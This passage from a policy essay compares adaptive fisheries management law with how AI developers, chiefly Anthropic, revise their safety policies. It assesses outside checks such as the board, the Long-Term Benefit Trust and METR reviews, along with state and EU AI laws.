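The rule's effect on decisions is clearer than its effect on fish. An American council can't lawfully do what the ministers did in seven cases out of ten, but it can still influence the limit indirectly because it appoints the scientific committee. Some of the pressure may therefore move from the vote on the limit to the choice of scientists. The same could happen at an AI company that picks its own evaluators.

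### A model law for changing plans

A catch limit is a single number that scientists can recalculate every year. Most adaptive plans have many more parts, and American law makes them slow to change. An agency usually has to publish a proposal, take public comments and then defend the result in court. Craig and Ruhl argue that no sensible agency wants to reopen a decision after going through that process.

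They drafted a model law that keeps the slow procedure for the main choices and removes it from the daily ones:

1. **Choosing the method.** The agency shows, on the best evidence available, that the problem suits adaptive management. It must publish its proposal and take comments. Opponents have 90 days to go to court.
2. **Writing the plan.** The agency sets out its goals, what it will monitor, which results would count as progress, and which would be bad enough to abandon the plan. It takes comments again and must also invite interest groups to help. Opponents have 30 days to sue, and a court can send back the whole plan if a required part is missing.
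3. **Adjusting under the plan.** The agency can change its measures without a new public process, and courts mostly stay out. In return, it must release monitoring data at least every six months and report every year on what it has changed. If either is two months late, anyone can sue to get it.

A plan lasts five years at most unless the legislature decides otherwise. After that, the agency has to explain what it has learned, justify any changes and take the next plan through the full process. The agency can end a plan with 30 days' notice if monitoring shows one of the results it listed as grounds for abandoning the plan. If the agency doesn't end it, members of the public can ask a court to order it to, though they need clear and convincing evidence.

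The model law would also have judges ask whether an agency's plan is a well-defined and reasonable way to make progress and reduce uncertainty. They would no longer ask how certain the agency is of reaching its final goal, since an agency that was certain wouldn't need to experiment.

Biber (2019), in *Craig and Ruhl's Model Adaptive Management Procedures Act*, supports the basic design but worries that an agency that wanted fewer lawsuits could write a sham plan to get the freedom that comes with one. Judges usually defer to agencies on technical questions, so they would defer to an agency's decision to give itself more discretion. Biber thinks that agencies mostly act in good faith but that even honest officials may overuse a procedure that keeps outsiders away.

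Biber's best example is a 1980s rule that required the US Forest Service to monitor native species. Environmental groups began to use it in court, and some judges held that timber sales could not go ahead without adequate monitoring. The Forest Service then revoked the rule, which suggests that a rule the regulated body can repeal may last only until someone enforces it.

Biber proposes several amendments. A second agency with the right expertise would review each plan, and judges would look harder at a plan that failed this review. At least every six years, the agency would have to show that adaptive management was still the right method. Environmental laws, which Craig and Ruhl's proposal would mostly suspend, would apply to the plan itself. Otherwise, Biber points out, a plan could in principle allow an endangered species to go extinct.

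These amendments would take time and money, and Biber admits that overly strict review would defeat the purpose of the law. The disagreement is mainly about how beneficial adaptive management is and how far to trust the people doing it. Biber suggests that an agency should, on average, gain no extra discretion by choosing adaptive management. By the same standard, an AI company should not get more freedom to release models by calling its policy a living document. AI companies have a stronger motive than the Forest Service to want discretion.

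### Who can check Anthropic

An outside check can fail because the checker can't see the evidence, can't publish a disagreement or can't stop the change. The table applies these three tests to the main checks on Anthropic, as its current policy and METR's latest work describe them.

| Checker | Sees the evidence? | Can publish a disagreement? | Can stop a change to the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
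| Board of directors | Yes | The policy gives it no such role | Yes |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Yes | It can ask for a public outside review | No, but the board must consult it |
| Annual compliance reviewer | Enough to check procedure | The policy doesn't promise publication | No |
| At least 200 employees | Yes, in unredacted Risk Reports | They can raise safety concerns in public | No |
| METR, in autumn 2026 | A great deal of it | Yes, after redactions | No |

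Only the board can stop a revision, and it is the least independent of the outside checks. Its directors oversee the business of Anthropic, which now has public shareholders. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, they may also consider its mission, but they must still decide how many lost sales a safety rule justifies.

The trustees are better placed to object because they have no financial stake. Since April 2026, they can request an outside review of a Risk Report, they must approve the choice of reviewers, and Anthropic must brief them regularly. But the board approves policy changes "in consultation with" the Trust, so it could overrule the trustees if they objected to a looser threshold. Their influence does go beyond consultation, since Anthropic designed the Trust to elect a majority of the board. However, replacing directors is slow, and a revision can take effect the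 day the company publishes it.

A small amendment would fix much of this. Anthropic already needs the Trust's approval for a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk. It could require the same approval for any change that loosens the policy. The board could still tighten the policy without the Trust's approval.

The Trust also has to use its powers. *Anthropic Risk Report*, on the blog thezvi, noted that the trustees had not requested an outside review of the August 2026 report and urged them to request one next time. METR reviewed two sections of that report under agreements with the company. That was useful, but a review that the trustees order is harder for executives to narrow or cancel.

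Anthropic is required to arrange a full outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that the company itself has judged to be past the automated research threshold. So it can avoid the obligation by concluding that a model is below the threshold, which is the judgement that most needs checking. In August it had not concluded that the threshold had been crossed, although METR later thought it plausibly had been.

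The next report, due by February 2027, will test this rule. Anthropic told investors in November that it had met the threshold, but also wrote that its newest model probably did not meet it. Anthropic could argue that no single model counts yet, but that would be hard to defend because it also promises an outside review in its plan for companies past the threshold.

The timing of these reviews is another weakness. Executives approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board and the Trust. Outside reviewers receive it within a week after that and have 30 days to comment. By then the company may already be acting on the report. Anthropic says it will try to move the review ahead of the board's, and may require this later.

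The annual compliance review is narrower. A third party checks whether Anthropic followed the main procedures in its policy, and the policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from the review. The company would pass even if it raised a threshold without any new evidence, as long as the right executives proposed the change, the board approved it after consulting the Trust, and the company published the new text on time with a changelog entry.

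Employees may notice problems that outsiders miss. They can report suspected breaches anonymously, and Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop them from raising safety concerns. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to completely unredacted Risk Reports, but Anthropic then narrowed that group to at least 200 people. Its reason, that some material is too sensitive to circulate widely in a growing company, is plausible. The same update let Anthropic divide a report among several outside reviewers, as long as at least one of them reads each section. This lets specialists review what they know best, but it may mean that nobody outside the company sees how the whole argument fits together.

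### The February report

METR's work shows how much a good reviewer can find. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of automating research. Most of its own tests had become too easy to settle the question, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* details how the survey worked.

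The key survey question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined on the form as a chance below 50 percent. Someone who put the chance at 1 percent would have ticked the same box as someone who put it at 45 percent. Employees were also told in the survey that it was a main input for ruling the higher safety level in or out, and one heading referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see".

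Five of the 16 at first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more sceptical on reflection. METR saw no sign of strong pressure, though it had only summaries of the conversations. The larger problem is that Anthropic followed up only with the people whose answers suggested danger. If one answer in five was a mistake, checking the five worrying answers would remove about one, leaving four. Checking the other 11 as well would find about two people who should have been worried, bringing the total to six.

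The missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no" came from one of these five. In its original review, METR treated this as a significant error and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

METR then wrote a second version of the review, based on the changes it expected Anthropic to make. The corrected report would make clear that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and one had not answered. This would make the survey's reported result accurate but would not improve the survey itself. METR dropped its objection to the count but kept its verdict that the evidence was inadequate.

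Part of the outside evidence that reassured METR was that people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. That was reasonable evidence for a model already in public use, but it couldn't have informed the decision to release the model. METR began its official review on 6 March and delivered the final versions on 27 April, too late to affect the release. The review could still improve later reports, and METR recommended a larger survey, neutral wording and measures that give earlier warning.

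### More access, more redactions

Anthropic could have vetoed METR's review of the February report. It didn't, and it made no redactions. METR said at the time that it wanted future agreements to allow redactions but no general veto.

The terms varied over the rest of the year. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Mythos 5.1 for its assessment and received Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, and METR then approved the final text. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic again had a veto and the right to redact. It used neither, though the reviewers made minor changes after hearing its comments.

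By then Anthropic had also accepted embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei had proposed them in September as the first of three steps towards a more careful industry, and Anthropic adopted them without waiting for other companies. This gave METR the access it needed for its autumn assessment.

METR's staff learned far more than earlier reviewers had, and the public saw less of the evidence. METR wrote in November that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

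That could be a good safety reason, since publishing a better training method might speed up a race that Anthropic wants to slow. But a company would also say this to protect a commercial secret. Both motives could be present, so outsiders can't tell from the explanation which mattered more.

METR had some protection against misleading cuts. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing. But METR also said that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and readers can't judge which is right without seeing that evidence.

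On 27 November, a committee of the British parliament asked about the redactions. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied a week later that the company could not provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Readers therefore have to trust METR, and they have decent grounds to. It has criticised Anthropic's evidence in public, and it disagreed with the company about whether the July models might have crossed the threshold. It also took no payment for the November assessment. But it does this work at the company's invitation, which gives it some reason to be gentle if it wants to be invited back. A second reviewer with the same access could check METR's reading of the hidden evidence without publishing any of it. A government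 body with a legal duty of secrecy could do the same, and the company would find it harder to withdraw that body's invitation.

### What the laws require

Laws can give outsiders powers that a company can't take back. So far, legislators have mostly used laws to make companies publish their own rules.

| Law or agreement | Does it set capability thresholds? | What must a company do when it changes its own? | Who checks? |
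|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No | Publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days | The state attorney general can sue |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No | Much the same as in California | The state can impose fines |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | No | Publish the new framework | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | No, only a computing threshold for which models face stricter rules | Keep assessing and reducing serious risks | The European Commission |
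| EU code of practice | No, signatories define their own risk levels | Send the update to the EU's AI Office, explaining how and why it changed | The AI Office |
| White House Accord | None announced | Nothing announced | Outside auditors whom the companies hire |

California's law has some force because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks and bars them from making materially false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. But the penalty is up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face these duties.

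The law requires a company to publish a justification for changing its framework, but it doesn't require evidence. Anthropic's appeal to its "underlying intent" in April 2026 might well count as a justification. The law makes it harder to change a framework secretly, but a company can still loosen one for a poor reason if it states the reason.

The duty may not even cover the most important document. Anthropic describes its scaling policy as voluntary and uses separate frameworks to comply with laws such as SB 53. OpenAI also has a second document for California and the EU. A company could therefore keep its legal framework modest and stable while freely rewriting its more ambitious one. Legislators could prevent this by applying the duty to every published safety commitment, though some companies might then publish fewer of them.

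Unlike the other two states, Illinois will require companies to undergo an outside audit every year. If auditors only compare a company's conduct with its current framework, however, they will miss any weakening of the framework that happened before the audit. They also need the earlier versions and the evidence behind each change.

The EU's rules have the strongest enforcement. The AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risk. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate such models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code of practice is a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act. Its requirement that developers explain updates comes closest to a check on drift. A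 regulator can ask for more if an explanation is weak, but a company can start using a looser threshold without waiting for the AI Office's approval.

Six large companies have agreed to follow the White House Accord, which is voluntary. Amodei describes it as advocating industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators. On 3 December 2026, the White House said the companies would hire outside auditors by the end of the month, but minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards they should audit against are settled. Since the companies choose and pay the auditors, much will depend on whether the standards let auditors publish their findings.

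None of these six arrangements has anything like the American catch limit, which a council can lower but can't raise above its scientists' recommendation.

### Would law freeze learning?

Companies have a serious argument against putting thresholds into law. The science is young, and a legislature might take years to correct a mistake. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic's threshold for automated research referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling the rate of progress or doubling researchers' productivity, which are quite different, and Anthropic clarified the wording in April. If a statute had contained the February text, developers might have spent years arguing in court about what it meant.

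The EU's computing threshold has a similar problem. As training methods improve, developers can build equally capable models with fewer calculations, so a fixed threshold slowly lets more dangerous models through. The Act therefore allows the Commission to change the threshold without a new law.

American fisheries law is even more flexible. Congress specified who recommends a catch limit and in which direction a council may depart from the recommendation, but left the number itself out of the statute. Scientists can therefore change their advice whenever a new survey arrives. A law for AI could likewise leave the threshold to technical experts and regulate only how a company may change it. Craig and Ruhl's model law is similar in that it requires a full process for the plan but allows quick adjustments under it.

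Anthropic's policy supports a larger role for outsiders. It recommends that third parties eventually decide which developers must make a safety case and whether the case is adequate. Amodei has also proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI systems can improve themselves. The company therefore objects only to particular kinds of law. The AI laws passed so far have hardly tested that objection, because none of them sets a fixed capability threshold.

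A better objection to legal duties is that a company has a reason to promise less if it can be fined for breaking its framework. The Forest Service reacted to lawsuits by repealing its monitoring rule, and a company could react by replacing numbers with words like "appropriate". A law can limit this by requiring every framework to include parts such as a measurable level, a deadline and a default, while letting the company or its evaluators choose the values.

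The rules for revision could also treat loosening and tightening differently. For example, a developer might have to give a regulator 30 days' notice, with evidence, before loosening a threshold or a safeguard, and the regulator could suspend the change if the evidence didn't support it. Tightening would take effect at once. This would delay a justified loosening by a month, which is short compared with the years of delay that companies fear from legislation.

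The rule would have delayed the changes that Anthropic and OpenAI made just before releasing Claude Opus 4 and o3. Each company could still have released its model on time if the model met the old rules. Otherwise, the company would have had to delay the release or argue for the change a month earlier.

A regulator can also give in to pressure. Biber describes how a political appointee badly compromised decisions on endangered species at the US Fish and Wildlife Service, and how lawsuits helped limit the damage. An AI law would need a similar second check, such as court review when a regulator approves a loosening without evidence. The regulator would also need to see at least as much as METR saw. If it received only the redacted version, it would have to approve or suspend changes based on evidence it couldn't read.
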